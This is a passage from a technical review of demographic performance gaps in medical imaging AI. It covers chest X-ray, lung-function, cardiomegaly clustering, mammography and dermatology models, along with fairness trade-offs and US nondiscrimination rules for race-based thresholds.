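Within a hospital, AUROC differed significantly between women and men only in PadChest, for 8 of 54 models. Seven of the eight detect cardiomegaly, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. FPR differences were much more common: 93 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 in CheXpert, 46 of 54 in PadChest, 36 of 90 in VinDr-CXR and none of 54 in the NIH data.

The results for age differed from those for race and sex. Within hospitals, the FPR varied significantly between age groups in 116 of 117 models and the AUROC in 64, so changing thresholds would not be enough to close the age gaps.

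Lotfinia and colleagues then compared patients who shared a hospital, an X-ray view, an age band or all three, and averaged the gaps. The table shows how many of the 117 models still had a significant difference.

| Patients compared within the same | Race, FPR | Insurance, FPR | Insurance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 | 116 | 59 |
| Hospital and view | 102 | 117 | 38 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 | 18 | 0 |
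| Hospital, view and age band | 88 | 38 | 0 |

Most of the insurance gap came from age. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the Medicare images, but only 28% of the Medicaid images and 32% of those from privately insured patients. Within age bands, the median FPR gap by insurance was 6.3 points, against 5.4 expected by chance, so most of the excess over chance disappeared. Splitting patients into smaller groups also makes real gaps harder to detect, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the gap within hospitals was still 8.9 points, against 2.0 expected by chance.

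The racial FPR gap mostly remained after matching. So did the gap between the sexes, which was significant in 101 to 107 models, depending on the comparison. No racial AUROC gap was significant in any comparison, but with hospital, view and age all matched, the critical value was 0.143, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

### Where the false positive gap comes from

The choice of encoder made little difference to the racial FPR gap. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial category and some on reports with demographic terms removed. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 points with race-balanced pretraining and 8.9 points with the natural mix. It was 9.3 points even with an encoder whose filters were random. The cause is more likely to be the images and labels used to train the final classifiers, or the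 test patients, since all these models shared them.

Differences in prevalence cannot produce the gap by themselves. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which error rates should match under different assumptions about the data. If patients with a disease look the same on X-rays in every group, and so do patients without it, any model that uses only the image will have the same sensitivity and FPR in every group, however much prevalence differs. An FPR gap therefore means the images labelled negative differ between groups.

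They could differ in body build, in how staff took the X-ray, in how often the label is wrong, or in what other disease they show. Lotfinia and colleagues did not match patients on other findings, although Plesner and colleagues had found that these greatly increase false alarms in commercial products. Co-occurring disease therefore remains a plausible cause of much of the racial gap.

### Equal error rates or equal meaning

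Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to give each group its own threshold with any trained model. They defined "equal opportunity" as the same sensitivity in every group when a positive result is desirable, such as a loan approval. "Equalized odds" requires both the same sensitivity and the same FPR in every group.

If two groups' scores differ only by a shift, one threshold per group achieves both goals. If the model ranks one group less well, matching both rates may require adding randomness. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in both groups but the FPR is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. One way to match the FPRs is to ignore the X-ray for one in seven patients in group A and flag 80% of those patients at random. This makes care worse for group A without improving it for anyone in group B, which is hard to defend in a hospital.

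A positive result can mean different things in different groups even when their error rates are equal, because positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are correct, also depends on prevalence. Suppose sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
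| Correct positive calls | 160 | 40 |
| False positive calls | 80 | 95 |
| PPV | 67% | 30% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the general relation while studying scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. If *p* is prevalence, then

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

Two groups with different prevalence cannot have the same PPV, FPR and sensitivity unless the model makes no false positives. For the low-prevalence group to reach a PPV of 67% at 80% sensitivity, its FPR would have to fall to 2.1%, which requires a better model. Raising the threshold could also bring the PPV to 67%, but if scores follow a bell curve, sensitivity in that group would fall from 80% to about 44%.

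*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients who score 0.3 have the disease. The average score in a group must then equal its prevalence. If sick patients average *a* and healthy patients average *b*, this means

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, or *b*/(1 − *a*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

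Two groups with the same *a* and *b* must therefore have the same prevalence, unless every sick patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that unequal performance is an unreliable sign of unfairness when the data reflect real differences in health. Even the best possible model will usually have different error rates in different groups. They recommend stating the assumed causes of the differences and reweighting the test patients to control for confounders. For triage, equal rates of missed disease may still be the better goal, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued.

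### A lung-function model with lower sensitivity in Asian patients

A model can have both shifted scores and worse ranking. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate lung function from chest X-rays at the Mississauga hospitals where Ahluwalia and colleagues had tested classifiers. The network predicts the share of a full, forced breath that a patient can exhale in the first second. A share below 0.70 indicates airflow obstruction. The test set contained 3,273 examinations from 708 patients.

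| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,054 | 616 |
| Prevalence of obstruction | 60% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 43% |
| Specificity | 67% | 81% |
| PPV | 77% | 51% |

A positive result multiplied the odds of obstruction by about 2.3 in both groups. The PPV was lower in Asian patients because a smaller proportion of them had obstruction.

The lower sensitivity and higher specificity in Asian patients suggest that the cut-off is too strict for them, but changing it may not close the performance gap. If the predictions follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.79 for white patients and 0.69 for Asian patients. Changing the cut-off to raise sensitivity in Asian patients to 75% would then reduce their specificity to about 51%, compared with 67% for white patients. These estimates are rough because the 95% confidence interval for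 sensitivity in Asian patients runs from 29% to 56%.

Nashnoush and colleagues had no record of patients' ethnicity, so they inferred it from surnames using US census data. They also did not hold age constant when comparing ethnic groups. Sensitivity was 30% and specificity 92% in patients aged 18 to 44, compared with 76% and 60% in those aged 65 to 74. If the Asian patients were younger, age could explain part of the gap.

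### Using race or sex to set a threshold

The argument for separate thresholds is that a shared one already produces unequal results. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR would detect more of their disease but also produce more false alarms. Withholding race from the model does not prevent the gap. Hardt and colleagues call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features can reveal the withheld attribute.

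The argument against separate thresholds is that a racial threshold applies a group's average to everyone in the group. If the gap comes from X-ray views or co-occurring disease, patients whose view and other findings are unusual for their group get the wrong correction. Setting thresholds by the cause, as Lotter did with views, would be more precise. Thresholds for small groups are also unreliable, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned. At 80% sensitivity, one fifth of positive images score below the threshold, so in a group with 20 positive images the threshold depends on the lowest four or five scores. Thresholds by sex are more reliable because both groups are large. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds remove the gaps without harming anyone.

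According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that adjust for race. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) is less absolute and offers criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as a variable.

US law restricts but does not ban the use of race in such tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in federally funded health care. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the federal health department's (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, explains that this covers decision-support tools. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also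 had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The letter describes race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. Its main example is a kidney-function equation that adjusted for race and led to fewer specialist referrals and transplant listings for Black patients.

The letter doesn't discuss thresholds, but the duty to look for risks would presumably apply to software that chooses a threshold by race, because it takes race as an input. An image-only model with a shared threshold doesn't take race as an input, even if its error rates differ by race, but the general prohibition still covers it.

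In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The Title VI rules, which cover race and national origin, have changed more. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how the health department dropped disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than another, as a shared threshold might. Setting thresholds by race is not a neutral policy, so this change would not obviously make it legally safer.

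### Lower thresholds for rare findings

A hospital can miss less disease in the worst-served group by lowering the decision threshold for everyone, which doesn't require knowing each new patient's race or sex. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared this with reweighting for rare findings. They trained one network in the standard way and another with a loss designed for rare findings, which also gave more weight to combinations of finding and patient group with few examples. They then kept the reweighted network's scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. Using validation images, they chose each threshold to give the highest sensitivity in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of positive calls correct.

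| Share of rare findings missed | Standard training | Reweighted | Reweighted, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, all patients | 67% | 47% | 27% |
| VinDr-CXR, worse-served sex | 71% | 51% | 16% |
| MIMIC-CXR, all patients | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| MIMIC-CXR, worst-served racial group | 96% | 95% | 88% |

In MIMIC-CXR, reweighting barely changed the results, while the new thresholds reduced missed findings in every type of group tested. The new thresholds also helped networks trained in other ways. The VinDr-CXR figures are much less certain because the test set contained only 56 rare findings. With the new thresholds, the rate of missed findings is lower for the worse-served sex than for all patients, presumably because about half the test images had no usable record of sex.

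The new thresholds produced many more positive calls. In VinDr-CXR, positive calls for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 examinations, although there were only 3.7 rare findings per 100 examinations. Requiring at least 10% of positive calls to be correct reduced them to 18.2, but the network missed 31% of rare findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the same requirement kept positive calls at 7.1 per 100 examinations, close to the original 6.4, but the network still missed 81% of rare findings.

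## Cardiomegaly: comparing recorded patient groups with groups found by clustering

Lotfinia and colleagues could compare only groups that appear in hospital records, such as race, sex and insurance. A model may also fail in a group that nobody has recorded, such as patients with a particular device. Olesen and colleagues searched for such groups to explain a known gap between women and men. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a similar search as a general audit and compared it with the usual analysis of recorded groups.

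A conventional network was trained to detect cardiomegaly on 178,684 images from CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more information about each patient, and tested on another 22,281. It detected 47% of cases at a score threshold of 0.5, which is strict for a finding that only about 15% of the images showed.

### Results for recorded groups

| Group | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
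|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,281 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Men | 13,134 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Under 60 | 10,032 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 60 and over | 12,229 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| White | 12,635 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 2,418 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Black | 1,164 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Normal body mass index (18.5–25) | 6,492 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
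| Body mass index over 40 | 711 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PA view | 2,960 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| AP view | 16,032 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The network missed fewer cases in Black patients and raised more false alarms, while its AUROC matched the overall figure. An upward shift in scores would produce this pattern. If scores are normally distributed, adding a third of a standard deviation to every score changes the overall sensitivity and specificity to almost exactly the figures for Black patients. A likely reason is the higher prevalence of cardiomegaly labels among Black patients in CheXpert, which would fit the race shortcut that Brown and colleagues found.

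In patients aged 60 and over, by contrast, the network missed more cases and also raised more false alarms. It therefore ranked their images less well, and a new threshold would not be enough to close the gap. The same seems true of patients with a body mass index over 40, although that group is small.

Among images that also showed edema, accuracy was 80%, compared with 87% overall. Prevalence explains most of that drop. If about a quarter of these images showed cardiomegaly, as the counts by Gogineni and colleagues suggest, a network with the same sensitivity and specificity as on all images would be right 82% of the time. But the AUROC was also lower (0.82), so edema may make an enlarged heart harder to recognise.

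### Why the X-ray view is a confounder

Radiologists often judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the maximum width of the heart's outline divided by the maximum width of the chest inside the ribs. On a PA view, a ratio above 0.50 suggests cardiomegaly. The ratio is unreliable on an AP view, partly because the heart is farther from the detector. Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, give two further reasons. The X-ray source is closer to a patient in bed, and very ill patients often cannot take or hold a full breath, which leaves the chest narrower and the heart wider.

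The effects of distance are simple geometry. An object's shadow is larger than the object by a factor of

*D*/(*D* − *d*)

where *D* is the distance from the source to the detector and *d* is the distance from the object to the detector. In an invented example, a heart is 14 cm wide and the chest is 29 cm wide.

| | PA view | AP view |
|---|---|---|
| Source to detector | 180 cm | 100 cm |
| Heart to detector | 8 cm | 16 cm |
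| Widest part of chest to detector | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Heart's shadow | 14.7 cm | 16.7 cm |
| Chest's shadow | 31.1 cm | 33.0 cm |
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The same heart can appear normal on a PA view and enlarged on an AP view. Truszkiewicz and colleagues mention a proposed cardiothoracic ratio cut-off of 0.55 for AP views but advise caution with it. Even on PA views, ratios between 0.45 and 0.55 do not reliably indicate heart size when checked against magnetic resonance imaging, according to *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*.

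Magnification should cause false alarms on AP views, as Bustos and colleagues found in PadChest. In CheXpert Plus, specificity was about the same on both views, but sensitivity differed. AP views outnumber PA views by more than five to one in the test set and presumably in the training set, so training probably adjusted the network to large heart outlines. Distance and breathing vary between bedside X-rays, which would still make it hard to tell a magnified heart from an enlarged one.

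View can therefore create a gap between patient groups. If 30% of one group's cases and 10% of another's were on PA views, and the rest were on AP views, sensitivity would be 50% in the first group and 47% in the second. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) recommends recording the view of every X-ray and checking for this bias. But view cannot explain the result for Black patients, because their specificity of 0.89 was lower than on either view and their sensitivity was slightly higher than on PA views.

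### How the clustering works

Bissoto and colleagues adapted a method from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It has five steps:

1. Record the cardiomegaly network's prediction for each image.
2. Run the image through CLIP, a separate network trained to match everyday pictures with captions, and condense its output to a shorter list of numbers.
3. Sort the validation images into 15 clusters, a number chosen in advance. The algorithm starts with provisional clusters, works out how well each image fits each one, updates the clusters and repeats.
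4. Assign each test image to the cluster it fits best, and compare performance in each cluster with performance on all the other images.
5. Describe each cluster by the recorded characteristics that are unusually common or rare in it.

In step 3, the probability that an image belongs to cluster *j* is proportional to

P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^*γ*

Here *z* is the list of numbers from CLIP, *ŷ* is the cardiomegaly network's prediction, and *γ* controls how much the prediction counts. Bissoto and colleagues set *γ* to 10. If an image's prediction is twice as likely in one cluster as in another, the prediction alone favours the first cluster by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

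In step 5, they kept a characteristic only if the difference between the cluster and the other images was statistically significant and reasonably large. For example, sex would barely qualify if the cluster was 50% female and the other images were 35% female.

Olesen and colleagues clustered the classifier's own features, which may lack details that the classifier learned to ignore. Using a separate network avoids this problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two approaches on everyday photographs, and features from separate networks identified known problem groups considerably better. Their original method also used the correct labels, which Bissoto and colleagues left out so that a hospital could assign new patients to clusters before diagnosis.

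### What the clusters contained

| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 17 | 15 |
| Images per group | 711–18,894 | 223–4,354 |
| Cardiomegaly prevalence | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.95 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |

Among the recorded groups, sensitivity was lowest for patients with a pneumothorax, at 0.39 with a margin of error of 0.25. Without that group, sensitivity ranges from 0.43 to 0.60, and the contrast with the discovered groups is even larger. The next table shows the three discovered groups with the lowest accuracy and four others with low sensitivity.

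| Group | Characteristics | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA view, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A0 | High body mass index, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
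| A14 | Support devices | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A11 | Negative predictions | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| A6 | None found | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

View had the strongest association with the clusters. Frontal and lateral images rarely shared a cluster, and AP and PA images rarely did either. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also found groups defined by view, using a different method on CheXpert. Only three of the 12 co-occurring findings were significantly associated with any cluster. Edema was associated with the most clusters, at seven. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, but these were enough to show that pacemakers were unusually common in A10.

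Much remained unexplained, including why sensitivity was 0.39 in A4 and 0.15 in A14 when both clusters had many support devices and no other clear characteristic. The clusters depend on the network that supplies the features. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four clusters were linked to lung disease and one to older age. A cluster of positive predictions and a cluster with many pacemakers appeared again.

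### How much of the wider range is built in

Sorting images partly by the network's predictions will produce extreme error rates even if the network works equally well for everyone. In a cluster made up only of positive predictions, sensitivity is 1, specificity is 0 and accuracy is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The overall results imply that this share is roughly 60%. Cluster A5 consists almost entirely of positive predictions, and its accuracy is 0.61.

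Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence cannot explain the gaps, because sensitivity and AUROC varied too and do not depend on prevalence. But both depend on how the images were selected. If scores follow bell curves that match the overall sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC is 0.85 for all images and about 0.68 for those above the threshold, because the easily recognised normal hearts are gone. A5 scored 0.67. Its low AUROC is therefore no evidence that the network works worse for some kind of patient, and Bissoto and colleagues report it as the only significant AUROC difference in the study. (The confidence intervals for patients under and over 60 do not overlap either, so that count looks too low.)

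The same reasoning applies in reverse to A11, whose negative predictions guarantee low sensitivity and high specificity. An earlier version of the work, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), showed that gaps between clusters widened as *γ* rose. The researchers set *γ* to 10 because higher values made the clusters less coherent. Clustering on the CLIP features alone and then measuring the gaps would give a fairer comparison with recorded groups.

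Small groups are a lesser problem here. Chance widens the measured spread between groups, as Lotfinia and colleagues allowed for in their test. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the size of the effect for the variance:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The variance in sensitivity across the 15 groups found by clustering is about 0.054, and the published confidence intervals imply that chance contributes about 0.002 of it. Those intervals understate the effect of chance because they treat repeated X-rays of one patient as independent, but chance would have to contribute many times more than 0.002 to explain the variance.

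Chance matters more for individual groups. A0's sensitivity of 0.10 has a margin of error of 0.10, which suggests that the group had about 35 cases and the network detected three or four. Bissoto and colleagues suggest manual assessment for patients like those in A0, who were men with a high body mass index. They also suggest it for older patients, because a cluster of older patients in the biomedical version had a sensitivity of 0.17. Yet sensitivity was close to the overall figure in all patients with a body mass index over 40 (0.47) and in all patients aged 60 and over (0.45). The clusters seem to consist of the low-scoring members of these groups, so their results do not apply to all men with a high body mass index or all older patients.

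A user study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), found the same weakness. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of everyday photographs and described where a model did badly. The researchers then tested each description on a wider sample of photographs that matched it. With groups from Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 35% for random collections of errors. The number of photographs in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct.

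Planted problems are a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, mostly to those with cardiomegaly, and the method separated all four combinations of the two. Less conspicuous problems are harder to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted 1,235 problems in photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, and Domino identified 36% of them.

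Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained cardiomegaly networks on data in which only 2% of the positive images were side-on views. On average, 62% of the ten images most typical of the best cluster belonged to this underrepresented group, compared with 30% of all misclassified images. When they introduced an artificial correlation between support devices and pneumothorax, the figures were 57% and 47%. For wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than looking at all the misclassified images.

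### Retraining with a discovered group

Bissoto and colleagues noticed the pacemakers in A10 and suspected that the network was using them as a shortcut. Many patients with pacemakers have heart disease, so a pacemaker can help predict cardiomegaly. The researchers retrained the network with a method that focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss, with groups defined by membership in A10. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the images with pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

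This is weak evidence of an improvement. With 200 images, half of them showing cardiomegaly, the standard error of balanced accuracy would be about three percentage points, as large as the gain. The result also covers only images with pacemaker labels, so it does not show whether the gap between these patients and others narrowed.

A larger set of experiments supports grouping patients by the cause of the errors. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, selected CheXpert training images so that pacemakers usually appeared with pleural effusion. The correlation held for 95% of images in one sex and 80% in the other. They built similar correlations into three non-medical datasets and retrained networks using different groupings. The table gives averages over the four datasets and two reweighting methods, measured on test data without the correlation.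 For CheXpert, the "cause" is the pacemaker and the "affected groups" are women and men.

| Groups used in retraining | Accuracy in the worse-served affected group | Gap between affected groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Affected groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Cause | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Cause and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cause, diagnosis and affected groups | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

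Giving women and men equal weight did not help because 87.5% of the reweighted CheXpert images still followed the pacemaker rule. Giving equal weight to each combination of pacemaker and diagnosis removed the correlation between the two, while grouping by pacemaker alone did not. A discovered group like A10 may therefore need to be combined with the diagnosis.

The groups do not have to be exact. When Alloula and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of the cause-and-diagnosis groups, accuracy in the worse-served group was still 74.1%, higher than with standard training. A cluster that captures only some of the pacemaker images could therefore be useful, provided the pacemaker really is the cause. Random groups generally made performance worse, and Alloula and colleagues advise against retraining on groups whose connection to the errors is unknown.

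## Mammograms, skin photographs and tissue slides

Mammograms, skin photographs and tissue slides have their own confounders, different from the chest drains and AP views that matter in chest X-rays. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Photographs of light and dark skin often show different diseases, and the colours on a tissue slide depend partly on the laboratory that stained it.

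### Breast screening

Digital breast tomosynthesis X-rays the breast from several angles and reconstructs it as a stack of thin slices. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured how often a commercial program gave false alarms on these scans. They used screening examinations done at one academic centre between 2016 and 2019, and included only women who were not diagnosed with cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that can precede cancer) in the next two years. From this group they randomly selected 4,855 women: 1,316 white, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic.

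Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood of False-Positive Results* identifies the program as iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0. The program produces a case score, which estimates how likely the examination is to show cancer, and a risk score for cancer within the next year. Nguyen and colleagues used the manufacturer's threshold for each score.

| Score | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio for a false positive (95% confidence interval) |
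|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Black | White | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Case | Asian | White | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Case | Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Case | Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Risk | Black | White | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Risk | Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Risk | Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

Breast density is the most obvious confounder, because dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, and younger women tend to have denser breasts. Nguyen and colleagues controlled for it by including race and ethnicity, age and density in one logistic regression, the method Chen and colleagues used for errors on chest X-rays. The odds ratio of 1.5 therefore compares Black women with white women of similar age and density. If 10% of the white women had a false positive, about 14% of otherwise similar Black women would.

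Breast density probably could not have produced much of the racial gap. Gichoya and colleagues found that density alone predicted whether a woman was Black or white with an AUROC of only 0.54, which is what an eight-percentage-point difference in the share of women with dense breasts would give. If 10% of women with dense breasts and 5% of other women had false positives, that difference would create a racial gap of 0.4 percentage points in the false-positive rate, whereas an odds ratio of 1.5 at similar rates means a gap of about 3 points.

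The risk score's age and density results are harder to call errors. Older women and women with dense breasts develop breast cancer more often, so an accurate risk score should be higher for them. If the same threshold applies to everyone, more of the women in these groups who stay healthy will exceed it.

Other findings on the mammogram could still explain part of the racial gap. RSNA published an example in which the program marked only calcified blood vessels as suspicious in a 59-year-old Black woman and gave the examination a case score of 96. If such calcifications are more common in one group, they would cause more false alarms in that group, as co-occurring findings did in the Danish chest X-ray study. The cohort included no cancers, so it cannot show whether the higher scores help the program detect more cancer in Black women.

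A larger study of a different product found no significant difference in performance by race, ethnicity or age. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer Detection*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit's INSIGHT DBT on 163,449 screening examinations from 59,358 women at four Emory hospitals. Black women had 46% of the examinations, although only 4% of the patients in the training data were Black. The program detected 73% of the 1,368 cancers found at screening, with an FPR of 7% and an AUROC of 0.91.

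The study was large enough to make that result informative for Black and white women. Each group had at least 70,000 examinations without cancer, so chance would rarely produce an FPR difference of more than about half a percentage point, even allowing for repeated examinations of the same woman. An odds ratio of 1.5 would have meant a difference of about 3 points. The sensitivity estimates are less certain, and the estimate for Hispanic women is based on only 27 cancers.

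Brown-Mulry and colleagues compared groups one characteristic at a time, so they did not control for breast density when comparing races. Density affected performance slightly, with an AUROC of 0.90 in dense breasts. The type of abnormality mattered more, with an AUROC of 0.85 for non-invasive cancers and 0.80 for examinations with calcifications. Some of the researchers work for Lunit. The study's result does not contradict the one for ProFound, since two products can behave differently, but it shows that a racial gap in false positives is not inevitable in breast screening.

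The scanner is another possible confounder. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a smaller share of a model's positive results were correct in Black women, most of whose mammograms came from one type of scanner. That share also depends on how common cancer is in each group, so it cannot by itself separate the effects of race, scanner and prevalence. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, an AI screening program performed considerably worse on Philips machines than on Siemens and GE machines, even with a separate threshold for each manufacturer. Nearly all of the Emory examinations (99.8%) came from Hologic scanners, so the manufacturer could not distort the comparison between groups, but the result may not hold for other machines.

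### Skin photographs

The best-known test of skin cancer models on dark skin uses 656 photographs from Stanford clinics. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled them into the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset in their 2022 paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how easily skin burns or tans in the sun. Types I and II are light, and V and VI are dark.

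For each photograph of dark skin, they looked for one of light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, taken within the same three-year period. If they found no exact match, they accepted a similar type of disease. This gave 208 photographs of light skin (49 malignant) and 207 of dark skin (48 malignant). Another 241 photographs showed intermediate skin tones and were not part of the matching.

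Three models did much worse on DDI than on their original test data. AUROC fell from at least 0.93 to 0.65 for ModelDerm, from 0.88 to 0.56 for DeepDerm and from 0.92 to 0.67 for a network trained on the HAM10000 dataset. All three had a lower AUROC on photographs of dark skin than on photographs of light skin.

| AUROC | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
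|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The last two columns matter because the matched groups had different mixes of disease. Of the malignant photographs, 42 of 49 on light skin showed a common cancer such as melanoma, compared with 16 of 48 on dark skin. The rest showed rarer cancers such as Kaposi sarcoma, which appeared seldom or never in the models' training data. Daneshjou and colleagues partly controlled for this by repeating the analysis on common diseases alone. The gap disappeared for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists but remained for the other two models. This second analysis included only 16 malignant photographs of dark skin, so each of its AUROCs for dark skin has a margin of error of more than 0.1.

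The published sensitivities allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of diseases contributed. ModelDerm detected 41% of malignancies on light skin and 12% on dark skin. If 86% of the malignancies on dark skin had been common ones, as on light skin, it would have detected about 22%. DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%, and the same adjustment raises the second figure to about 29%. The disease mix therefore accounts for perhaps a third of ModelDerm's gap and a seventh of DeepDerm's. (The HAM10000 network called almost everything benign at its original threshold, so its sensitivity says little about skin tone.)

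Daneshjou and colleagues also found no significant difference in image quality between photographs of light and dark skin. DeepDerm made more mistakes on photographs with rulers or pen marks, but these were less common on dark skin, so they could not explain its worse results there.

Labels are another possible source of the gap. Every DDI label comes from a biopsy, but many training sets use the opinions of dermatologists who saw only a photograph. When three dermatologists judged the DDI images from the photographs alone, their majority vote detected 93% of common malignancies on light skin and 62% on dark skin. Specificity was higher on dark skin (79% against 61%) and the AUROC was almost the same, which is consistent with the dermatologists needing more evidence to call a lesion malignant on dark skin. A model could learn this habit from such labels, and a test set labeled the same way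 would hide it, as Bernhardt and colleagues warned about X-ray labels.

Further training on DDI closed the gap in the two models that Daneshjou and colleagues could modify. They trained each model on 60% of the photographs and tested it on 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. They take this as a sign that the models had lacked diverse training data. But the new photographs added rare diseases and biopsy labels as well as dark skin, so the experiment does not show which of these helped. The test photographs also came from the same clinics as the training photographs, and each test set had about ten photographs of malignancies on dark skin.

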